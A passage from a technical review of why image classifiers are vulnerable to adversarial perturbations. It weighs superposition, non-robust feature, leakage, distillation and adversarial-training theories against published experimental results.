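Stevinson and colleagues included this test to rule out low capacity as the cause of the vulnerability. As the layer got wider, accuracy rose on both clean images and blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones, while robust accuracy hardly changed. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions, and only 15% with ten. Reducing superposition in this layer therefore does almost nothing for robustness, so most of the vulnerability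 must have another source, perhaps superposition in earlier layers or something other than superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

The consistent arrangements may also be specific to imperfect classifiers. A network pretrained on millions of photographs and then trained on CIFAR-10 reached almost 100% accuracy, and the order of the classes in its narrow layer varied at random between training runs. If the arrangement determines how well attacks transfer, attacks that exploit this layer should transfer poorly between such networks.

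### Robustness as a property of the arrangement

For Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is robust depends on the data and the attacker's budget. Under superposition, it also depends on which other features share its dimensions. A beak detector with its own dimension responds only to evidence of beaks, but one that overlaps with fur and wheels also responds to those. Its output can therefore be a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though the beak, fur and wheel directions are each sound. It is fragile only because the network has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

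If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, the remedy is to remove them from the images, whereas if crowding causes it, the remedy is to give the network more dimensions or have it represent fewer features. Stevinson and colleagues note that larger models are only slightly more robust, but argue that larger models also represent more features. If so, comparing models of different sizes cannot test the hypothesis on its own.

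Small effects can also add up when features don't have to share dimensions. Allen-Zhu and Li's network has at least one neuron for every feature, but its dense mixtures still let an attacker combine many weak matches.

### How much do neurons mix concepts?

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

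Other studies of language models agree that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, rather than only at what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, responds to questions about both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but in both cases it contributes the name "John".
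- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step of one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Owen Lewis, who co-wrote the superposition paper with Gorton, is also an author of this one. It still describes some neurons as genuinely mixed.

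The result on sparsity depends partly on whether one counts the share of neurons or their total number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open language models with the same allowed rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest needed about twenty times as many in total.

Language models differ from image classifiers in both architecture and data, so these figures provide little direct evidence about why small perturbations fool classifiers of photographs. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more relevant. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the model's size and training data the same. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts,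 such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones. This conflicts with the idea that networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together.

However, features can be in superposition even when each neuron responds to only one concept. In a language model, according to Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a space that all the layers share. If there are more neurons than dimensions in that space, some of these vectors must overlap. Conversely, superposition is only one possible reason why a neuron responds to several concepts, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains.

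The same happens in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be perpendicular, however clean the neurons are. If the directions cover the space evenly, an L2 attacker gains a factor of only 1.4 by the formula above. Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit interference again at every layer. A factor of 1.4 at each of 18 layers would multiply to about 400, but only if the best change at each layer also produced the best change at the next.

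Cammarata's modified InceptionV1 could be used to test this view. If mixed neurons cause much of the vulnerability, the modified network should be considerably harder to fool than the original.

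## Are non-robust features useful in their own right?

The main evidence that non-robust features are useful in their own right comes from the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network trained on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's target classes learned to classify ordinary photographs. Two responses published in August 2019 suggested that the new network might instead have learned from traces of robust features or copied the network that produced the perturbations.

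### How much robust features leak

With random targets, robust feature leakage could account for part of the result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how accurate a classifier could be using leakage alone. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, each a weighted sum of pixel values. A formula gives the effect of the worst perturbation on a linear feature, so Goh could certify robustness within an L2 distance of 0.25 without running attacks. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

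It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets, where guessing would give 10%.

Goh presents the 23.5% as part of a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. Goh's total for fixed targets, 44%, does match their CIFAR-10 result of 43.7%, so the 88% probably comes from the Restricted ImageNet column by mistake. Leakage looks more important with the correct total, because robust linear features could then supply about a quarter of the accuracy above the 10% expected by guessing (13.5 of 53.3 points), instead of about a sixth.

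Non-linear robust features might leak more, so Goh calls the figure a weak lower bound. The figure also measures what a classifier could learn from these features, which may differ from what the actual network learned.

Goh found no leakage with fixed targets. The score is below 10% because robust features point to the wrong class there. The attack that made the images had a budget of 0.5, twice the distance at which Goh certified the features, so it could have reversed some of them, but the low score suggests that it left most of them intact.

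In their reply to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues accept the concern and say that it was one of their reasons for creating the fixed-target dataset. The case for useful fragile features therefore rests mainly on the fixed-target result. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated both versions on three datasets with three kinds of perturbation:

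| Dataset | L2, random | L2, fixed | L-infinity, random | L-infinity, fixed | Few pixels, random | Few pixels, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 0.71% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% | 10.5% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% | 54.9% | 16.8% |

Every fixed-target network did better than chance on CIFAR-10, but the result on digits depends on the attack. When the attack changed only a few pixels, the new network learned to match the visible digit to its wrong label and got almost every test image wrong. The gap between random-target and fixed-target results doesn't measure leakage, because robust features in the fixed version lead the network to wrong answers.

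### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left out the perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new ResNet-18, trained on these unmodified images with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

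Two further experiments went further from ordinary learning:

- Wallace scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network to fit them all. A new network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, gave 23 of the 32 original points their original label. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time.
- A network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing then read 91.04% of real digits correctly.

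Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation. The labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about that network, and a new network trained on them partly recovers that information.

Ilyas and colleagues reply that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It must be copying features, as they claim. The mistakes in Wallace's experiment also carry information about features. A half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog". The new network learns from such labels that green suggests frogs, which is true often enough to help on the test.

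They also point to Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations. Those images also get their new labels from a trained network, but a new network learned nothing useful from them, so distillation alone doesn't explain the difference. Ordinary perturbations must contain something that other networks can learn and that also holds for new photographs.

The random points don't contradict this. Wallace scored the new network on the same points that the original network had memorised, whereas neither network in the CIFAR-10 experiment had trained on the test images. No network could have predicted the labels of new random points. But the result does show that a network's adversarial examples can pass on what it has memorised, even if there is no real pattern in it.

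*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* gives a geometric version of the copying idea. In this model, ordinary images lie on a surface, and the decision boundary runs close to the surface and bends around each training image. Suppose the boundary passes at a distance ε above a photograph of a cat. The attack moves the photograph to 2ε above the surface, where it gets the label "dog". The new network's boundary then bends to pass ε below the moved image, which is where the original boundary was, so the unmodified cat is on the "cat" side again. This explanation doesn't require fragile patterns in the data. It is harder to reconcile with Nakkiran's perturbations, which also pushed images across the original network's boundary but did not lead a new network to recover that boundary.

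### Perturbations as blends of the training images

Kumano and colleagues work out what a new network can recover in a simple case. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the network has one hidden layer. The training images x₁, …, x_N are nearly perpendicular to one another. Earlier work had shown that, after unlimited training, such a network makes the same decisions as the linear score

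s(z) = λ₁y₁(x₁ · z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N · z),

where the λ are positive weights. Each training image votes for its own class, and its vote is stronger the better it matches the new image z.

The best L2 attack on this score moves the image along v or −v, where v is the sum of all the λyx, scaled to length 1. Every such perturbation is a faint blend of the whole training set, with the target class's images added and the other class's subtracted.

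Now let tₙ be the target label for image xₙ. The attacker saves the image xₙ + εtₙv with the label tₙ. The new network also ends up with a linear score, to which each saved image contributes its label times itself:

tₙ(xₙ + εtₙv) = tₙxₙ + εv.

The label disappears from the second term because tₙ × tₙ = 1 whichever class the attacker chose. The new network's score for z is therefore a weighted average of the tₙ(xₙ · z), plus ε(v · z). The first part comes from the visible images and their new labels, and the second is the original classifier's score, scaled down.

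With random targets, the visible images mostly cancel out. Suppose every match with z is about 1 in size and ε is 0.1. With 10,000 training images, the first part is typically about 0.01 and the second is 0.1, so the new network follows the original classifier. With only 25 images, the first part would be about 0.2 and could outweigh the second.

#### Fixed targets in the same model

With two classes and fixed targets, every label is wrong, so the visible images no longer cancel out. If all the images have length R and equal weights, the first part is −(R/√N)(v · z), which opposes the second. The new network recovers the correct classes only if ε is larger than R/√N.

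The theorem doesn't allow this, because it requires the perturbed images to stay nearly perpendicular, which keeps ε below about 0.58 × R/√N. A perturbation that small can't change the original network's answer on its own training images, since that also takes more than R/√N. If one applies the formula beyond its proven range, fixed targets start teaching the new network the correct classes at the same ε at which the attack starts to fool the original network.

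The theorem therefore explains the random-target result but not the more important flipped-label result. Kumano and colleagues discuss flipped labels, but they also assume that standard classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features.

#### Wider networks and arbitrary data

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, remove the condition that images are perpendicular. They assume instead that the hidden layer is so wide that its weights barely move during training. A one-step gradient perturbation of xₙ then points along

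y₁Φ(xₙ, x₁)x₁ + … + y_NΦ(xₙ, x_N)x_N + a remainder,

if every training image has the same influence on the loss. The factor Φ is larger for training images that resemble xₙ, so these contribute more to the blend. The remainder matters less as the number of pixels and the training time grow.

The original and new networks provably agree on any input that meets three conditions. The original network's simplified score must be far enough from zero, the new network's must be too, and the two scores must have the same sign. More pixels always help, while more images, longer training and larger perturbations help only up to a point.

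The required width grows with at least the square of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, that square is about 9.4 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. In their experiment with 100-dimensional artificial data, about 100 neurons were enough. They also note that a shallow network's perturbations contain only the training images, whereas attacks on deep networks probably exploit more abstract features.

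#### Does the theory support the feature reading?

The evidence supports one part of the explanation, that perturbations that look like noise can carry a great deal of information about the classes, and that a new network can use this information.

But the theory weakens the inference that the data must contain separate fragile patterns. In one experiment, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on images of pure noise labelled by coin toss, so nothing in the data could predict the label of a new input. They then perturbed fresh noise towards random targets and trained a new network on it. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 perturbed inputs, the new network gave the original labels to 99% of the first network's training inputs, even though it had not been trained on them, compared with 50% when the perturbations were left out.

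For photographs, the recovered classifier also works on new images, so it must contain real information about the classes, as the original network's test accuracy had already shown. In the model, the new network recovers the whole classifier, which is a blend of training images that need not be individually fragile. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the blend is still a useful, non-robust feature if a small perturbation reverses it, but it isn't a separate fragile pattern in the images. Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust.

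They also tried real datasets, again adding perturbations to noise instead of to images so that the new networks could not learn from objects in the pictures. These networks were 28–33% accurate on digits and 26–30% on clothing, but about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to learn anything from one that applies to the other.

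### Useful for which kind of learning?

All of these experiments test features by training a network to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help methods that learn without labels. They tried three:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.
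- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, in two versions. One kept the features of an adversarially trained network and the other those of a standard network. They trained each method on each version, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting network's outputs and tested it on ordinary images. The scores below, for Tiny-ImageNet, are accuracies divided by what the same method achieves when trained on the original images:

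| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (with labels) | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion model | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues summarize each type of feature by its worst score across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, this is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, they report 0.672 and 0.134, although the lowest non-robust score they list is 0.074. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, and compare them to a backdoor, an arbitrary mark that an attacker plants in training images to stand for a class.

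The comparison with backdoors isn't exact, because a planted mark doesn't occur in ordinary test images and so can't help to classify them. The faintness of the non-robust patterns can also explain the low scores. In the non-robust version, each image still looks like the unrelated photograph it started from, and the pattern that matches its label is a change with an L2 length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image. A method that never sees labels is unlikely to preserve such a faint pattern, and the linear classifier can't use what the network has discarded. The test therefore shows that these methods ignore the pattern, but not that the pattern fails to predict the class.

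Li and colleagues' reverse test avoids this problem. They extracted fragile patterns from a contrastive network by optimising images that started as random noise, then trained new networks on the resulting images. A contrastive network reached 60.02% on CIFAR-10, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%. When the images started as photographs, the scores were 41.80% and 22.18%. Supervised training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so one would expect a supervised network to learn these fragile patterns if their usefulness depended only on the data. Its poor scores suggest that whether a network can use a fragile pattern depends heavily on how the network learns.

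#### Medical images

Mouton and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. Their networks scored above chance, which shows that the effect isn't peculiar to everyday photographs. These scores don't conflict with Li and colleagues' measurements, because the networks were all trained with labels.

The network trained only on relabelled chest X-rays scored 81.62%, against 50% for guessing. These scores are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight. Across the datasets, adversarial training, which discourages fragile features, lowered scores on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 points. On retinal scans, the standard network scored 82.90% and the adversarially trained one 72.60%. On corrupted retinal scans, as with the tissue slides, the adversarially trained network did better, scoring 60.90%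 against 27.72% for the standard one.

Leakage may have helped these networks, because Mouton and colleagues used random targets and ran no fixed-target version. They describe the visible features as uncorrelated with the new labels, which implies that about half of the X-rays kept their correct label. If the target had always differed from the true class, every label would have been wrong, since there were only two classes, and leakage could not have helped.

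Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the networks trained on relabelled images had a robust accuracy of about zero. A network that relied mainly on leaked robust features should have kept some robust accuracy, so this is evidence that leakage is not the full explanation. It doesn't rule out that the networks used both robust and non-robust features, since such a network can also fail completely under attack.

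### Isolating single features

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) isolates particular fragile features, which the relabelling experiments do not do. It studies extremely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical solution. In such a network, a fixed function Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on image x′ changes the output for image x. The trained network's output depends only on the training labels and the kernel's values.

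Tsilivis and Kempe arrange the similarities between all pairs of training images in a matrix, and split it into its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The network's output then becomes a sum of separate functions,

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) × (similarities of x to the training images · vᵢ) × (vᵢ · training labels).

Each fᵢ turns an image into a number, so it is a feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. One can use its sign as a classifier, measure its accuracy on held-out images, and then attack it.

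For CIFAR-10 cars and aeroplanes, many of the first 100 features predicted the class but failed under a one-step attack. These features looked random to people when plotted as images. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and a few were easy to interpret. One seemed to track the main colour of the image and another its horizontal edges. The leading features were similar across seven kernels, which correspond to different architectures.

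This evidence doesn't depend on relabelled images, so neither leakage nor distillation can explain it. But Goh's contaminated features would also predict the class and fail under attack. Tsilivis and Kempe don't rule these out, so their features alone can't show that the fragile part is useful. They also visualised only fairly simple models, because the calculation takes a lot of computing power.

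In their very wide networks, gradient descent fits the features with the largest eigenvalues first, so the networks learn robust features early and fragile ones later. Li and Li's patch model learns them in the opposite order. The two models differ in both data and training, and the kernel stays fixed in very wide networks, so the runaway growth that produces Li and Li's result can't occur.

### Shapes that people can recognise

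If fragile features are patterns that people can't see, perturbations should look meaningless, and a single one usually does. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that noise was hiding something recognisable, and that each network's perturbation showed only part of it. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and attacked each one with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph.

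The averaged perturbations showed outlines. For attacks meant to cause any mistake, the average looked like a negative of the object in the photograph, which lowers the object's contrast. Attacks meant to cause a particular classification tended to add features of that class. For one attack of the first kind, people who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing.

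The visible part also does much of the damage. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. With changes of 0.02 per pixel value, about 5/255, the researchers compared different parts of the averaged perturbations:

- Perturbing only the area inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack.
- Perturbing only the background reduced it to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

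These shapes fit the idea that perturbations are blends of training images, and they suggest one way robust features could leak into relabelled data. They reveal less about the perturbation from any single network, because averaging over 270 networks keeps what the networks share and removes what is peculiar to each. A test network correctly classified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Menn and colleagues also say that their findings don't rule out other causes.

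A recognisable shape also isn't necessarily a robust feature. An outline drawn at 5/255 is far too faint to hide the real object from a person, so a network that changes its answer because of the outline is responding to a fragile signal.

### What each result rules out

| Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Goh: 23.5% from robust linear features with random targets | Crediting the whole random-target score to fragile features |
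| Goh: 6.81% with fixed targets | Leaked linear features as the explanation of the 43.7% |
| Wallace: 49.7% from unmodified, mislabelled images | The idea that a network can learn from wrong labels only if the images contain perturbations |
| Kumano and colleagues: 99% recovery of random labels | The idea that learning from perturbations always requires a real pattern in the data |
| Li and colleagues: low scores without labels | The idea that every kind of training uses the same fragile features |
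| Mouton and colleagues: above chance on five medical datasets | The idea that only everyday photographs show the effect |
| Tsilivis and Kempe: many accurate but fragile kernel features | The idea that a network's output contains no identifiable features of this kind |
| Menn and colleagues: 80.7% recognition by people | The idea that perturbations are pure noise |

Despite these results, the fixed-target experiment remains good evidence that standard networks use something fragile that also predicts the class of new photographs. But a blend of individually robust features could produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't prove that the images contain separate fragile patterns.

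## Does adversarial training replace, clean or discard learned features?

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, but researchers disagree about how the weights change. In Li and Li's theory, the robust direction overtakes the non-robust one. In Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification*, each neuron keeps the feature it had and loses only a small impurity. Adam Elimadi argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the network stops representing non-robust features.

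### What each theory predicts

The earlier worked examples give rough estimates of how much adversarial training changes the direction of a neuron's weights in two of these theories. For Li and Li's simulation, the simplified growth rules gave a robust coefficient of about 0.05 and a non-robust one of about 1 after standard training. After adversarial training, the robust coefficient was about 1.25 and the non-robust one about 0.1. If one neuron held both coefficients, its weights after standard training and after adversarial training would point more than 80 degrees apart. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, the mixture makes up 7% of a neuron's squared length, and removing it turns the weights by only 15 degrees.

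| | Li and Li | Allen-Zhu and Li | Elimadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a standard network contains | Mostly non-robust directions | Robust features, each with a small fragile mixture | Robust and fragile features |
| What adversarial training does | Makes the robust direction grow until it dominates | Removes the mixtures | Removes the fragile features |
| Neurons' weights, compared with standard training | Very different direction | Nearly the same direction | No prediction |
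| Number of features | No prediction | The same | Lower |

The theories also assume different starting points. Li and Li compare two networks that each start from random weights, while Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from a standard network. Li and Li's growth rules would give a different result starting from a standard network. The attack would erase the non-robust direction from the images, so B would stay the same while A grew, and the network would gain a robust feature without losing the non-robust one.

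### How far the weights turn

To measure how far a neuron's weights turn, one has to find the same neuron in both networks. Two networks that start from identical random weights can soon drift apart because of the randomness in training. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained a single ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 in stages:

1. Train the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs.
2. Choose a layer, freeze all the layers before it, and reset it and all later layers to random weights.
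3. Give the reset layers 50 epochs of standard training.
4. Train the same layers adversarially until the network is as accurate as it was after step 1, both on clean images and under attack.

The attack was a version of PGD with an L2 budget of 1. After step 3, the network had more than 80% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. After step 4, it had more than 65% accuracy on clean images and more than 42% under attack.

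For most neurons in the chosen layer, the weights before and after step 4 had a high cosine similarity, typically at least 0.8 according to Allen-Zhu and Li. Two unrelated vectors with hundreds or thousands of weights would have a cosine similarity close to zero. The neurons' cosine similarity with their random starting weights was mostly below about 0.2. So standard training had already moved the neurons most of the way to where adversarial training left them.

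But a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, and 36% of the new vector's squared length is then perpendicular to the old one. That allows a much larger change than removing a 7% impurity. Allen-Zhu and Li also ended step 4 early because neurons might otherwise change too much, and two could even swap places. Stopping early makes a high cosine more likely. The experiment shows that a network can become robust while most of its neurons keep roughly their old direction, but they might not keep it with longer training.

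#### Standard training on top of robust layers

In step 3, the frozen layers came from an adversarially trained network, yet standard training of the layers after them produced a network with 0% robust accuracy. The frozen layers must therefore still have passed on small changes in the image, which the later layers learned to depend on. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training removes all fragile information from a layer. It is easier to explain if fragility depends on how later weights combine their inputs.

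### Why a small turn can remove most of the vulnerability

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on one pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.005 on each of the other 3,071. Setting all the small weights to zero turns the weight vector by 15 degrees (a cosine of 0.96). With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker could move the neuron's output by 0.51 before this change but only 0.03 after it. The small weights hardly affect the angle because it depends on their squares, but the attacker's effect on the output depends on the sum of their absolute values.

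The reverse is also possible. A neuron could turn 90 degrees from one fragile direction to another and stay just as vulnerable.

The angle between a neuron's old and new weights also doesn't determine how to describe the change. Suppose the weights are 0.8 of a robust direction plus 0.6 of a fragile one, where the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors. If adversarial training removes the fragile part, the cosine between the old and new weights is 0.8. We could say that the neuron lost an impurity, that the network discarded a feature, or that the robust direction came to dominate. Much of the disagreement between the three theories is over which description to use for the same change.

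Other measurements of weights don't show which theory is right. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) trained standard networks further against attacks. The weights became sparser and varied along slightly fewer directions, as one would expect if many neurons lost the same dense mixture. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) found that standard and robust networks had differently distributed filter weights in three architectures, but that could happen under any of the theories.

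Small changes in individual neurons can still add up to a large change in the whole network. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured how closely networks agree, image by image, on the evidence for one class over another. Nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another but were much less similar to standard networks. This is compatible with purification of each neuron, but the high cosines don't mean that the networks do nearly the same thing.

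### What a network can classify from each kind of feature

For photographs, Li and Li measure "feature learning accuracy" instead of comparing weights. This is the share of images a network classifies correctly when only one kind of feature indicates the class. In their artificial data, they can isolate one kind of feature by replacing the other's direction with zeros.

For real images, they use the method behind Ilyas and colleagues' robustified dataset, which rebuilds each image to match its outputs in a reference network. A standard reference network gives the non-robust version of the dataset, and an adversarially trained one gives the robust version. They then train fresh networks on the original images and test them on both versions as training proceeds. The final accuracies, for three datasets with ten classes each, were as follows (SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers):

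| Dataset | Training | Under attack | On non-robust images | On robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN | Standard | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

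The L-infinity budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two.

On all three datasets, the order of the last two columns reverses, as Li and Li predict. But most of the change comes from the non-robust images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on these images falls by 81 points, while accuracy on the robust images rises by less than 7 points. The standard network could already classify most of the robust images, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that standard training learns a large part of the robust features.

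This doesn't strictly contradict Li and Li's theory, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score. A network with a tiny A could classify robust images correctly as long as nothing else in those images affected the scores more. Feature learning accuracy therefore measures whether a network can use a feature on its own, not the relative sizes of A and B.

The fall to 10.88% also doesn't distinguish between the three theories, because all of them predict it. The patterns that indicate the class in the non-robust images are very faint, so a network that doesn't respond to faint changes will classify those images badly, regardless of how it came to be that way.

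A second experiment measures which features can change a network's classification when both robust and non-robust features are present. Li and Li perturbed photographs of dogs, within 8/255, until a reference network's outputs were close to those for a random cat. A separate standard network classified the perturbed images as cats 80.4% of the time when the reference network was standard, and 9.6% when the reference network was adversarially trained. For an adversarially trained target network, the figures were 15.2% and 26.0%. This reversal is better evidence that adversarial training shifts the balance between features. For cars and aeroplanes, though, both kinds of perturbation fooled the adversarially trained network less than 3% of the time, so there was little to compare.

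Li and Li's theory also predicts that the robust direction starts growing rapidly only late in adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the neural tangent kernel changed less in adversarial training than in standard training and settled fairly early, which fits the theory less well. If the kernel is nearly fixed by then, the rest of training mainly reweights features that the network already has.

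### Dropping features in a toy network

Elimadi's evidence that adversarial training discards features comes from Gorton and Lewis' toy networks, which compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi counts a feature as dropped if its direction vector is shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels, which ranged from 78% to 90% of features absent from the input.

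Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there. Both kinds of network drop most features when inputs are less sparse, and neither drops any when inputs are very sparse.

The dropped features also interfered with other features more than the retained ones did. To measure this, Elimadi scales each feature's direction to length 1 and adds up its overlaps with the other directions. Retained features had totals near −1, the value for a feature stored directly opposite one other feature.

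We can't conclude from this measurement that the networks dropped features because those features interfered. A dropped feature's vector is almost zero, so scaling it up gives a direction that the network hardly uses. The feature's overlaps after training are therefore weak evidence of how much it interfered before the network dropped it. The published formula also adds up overlaps between the 20 hidden dimensions, not between the 100 features, so it is unclear exactly what the reported numbers measure.

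#### Features labelled in advance

A second dataset gives a clearer result. Elimadi labelled 30 of the 100 features as robust and multiplied their values by 6, then labelled the other 70 as non-robust and multiplied theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

In this dataset, however, "non-robust" means weak. The attack's L2 budget was 10% of the average input's length, or about 1, which is several times what it takes to erase any one weak feature but too little to erase a strong one. Rebuilding the weak features also did little to reduce the loss. Because the loss squares each error, failing to rebuild a feature of strength 0.2 adds only 1/900 as much to the loss as failing to rebuild one of strength 6. The dataset also has no classes, so the weak features don't meet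 Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, which requires them to predict a label.

The experiment, whose setup Elimadi describes as an approximation, shows that adversarial training can make a network discard features that an attacker can erase. This agrees with the rule in Li and Li's theory that a direction stops growing when the perturbation budget exceeds its strength.

### When the number of features goes up

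If adversarial training mainly discards features, classifiers should represent fewer of them afterwards. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that whether they do depends on the task and the size of the network.

They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's outputs, calculate each feature's share p of the total activation, and define the number of effective features as

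F = exp( −Σ p · ln p ).

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is 2.6. F can therefore fall without any feature disappearing.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with PGD at several strengths and compared them with standard networks:

- With two classes of digits or clothing, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value.
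- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers.
- Networks with a single layer of 8 neurons lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in deep ones. In a network a quarter as wide, the rise in deep layers vanished.

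They conclude that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while a network with a demanding task and little capacity has to cut some features. The toy networks, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, would belong to the second group, so Elimadi's result and theirs can both be right.

Some of the measured rise may come from the attack, though. Bereska and colleagues combine measurements on clean and attacked images, and they attack each network at the strength used to train it. More strongly trained networks were therefore tested on more strongly perturbed images, and stronger perturbations can activate more features regardless of training. The number of features also did not always rise. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training increased it and strong training reduced it.

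A different measure, feature diversity, suggests that adversarial training discards some of what a network learns. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made a network's internal outputs for an image and its perturbed copy more alike, but made its features less diverse. This can be consistent with a higher feature count in deep layers, because a network can divide a smaller range of variation among more features.

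### Can a network separate the two kinds of feature?

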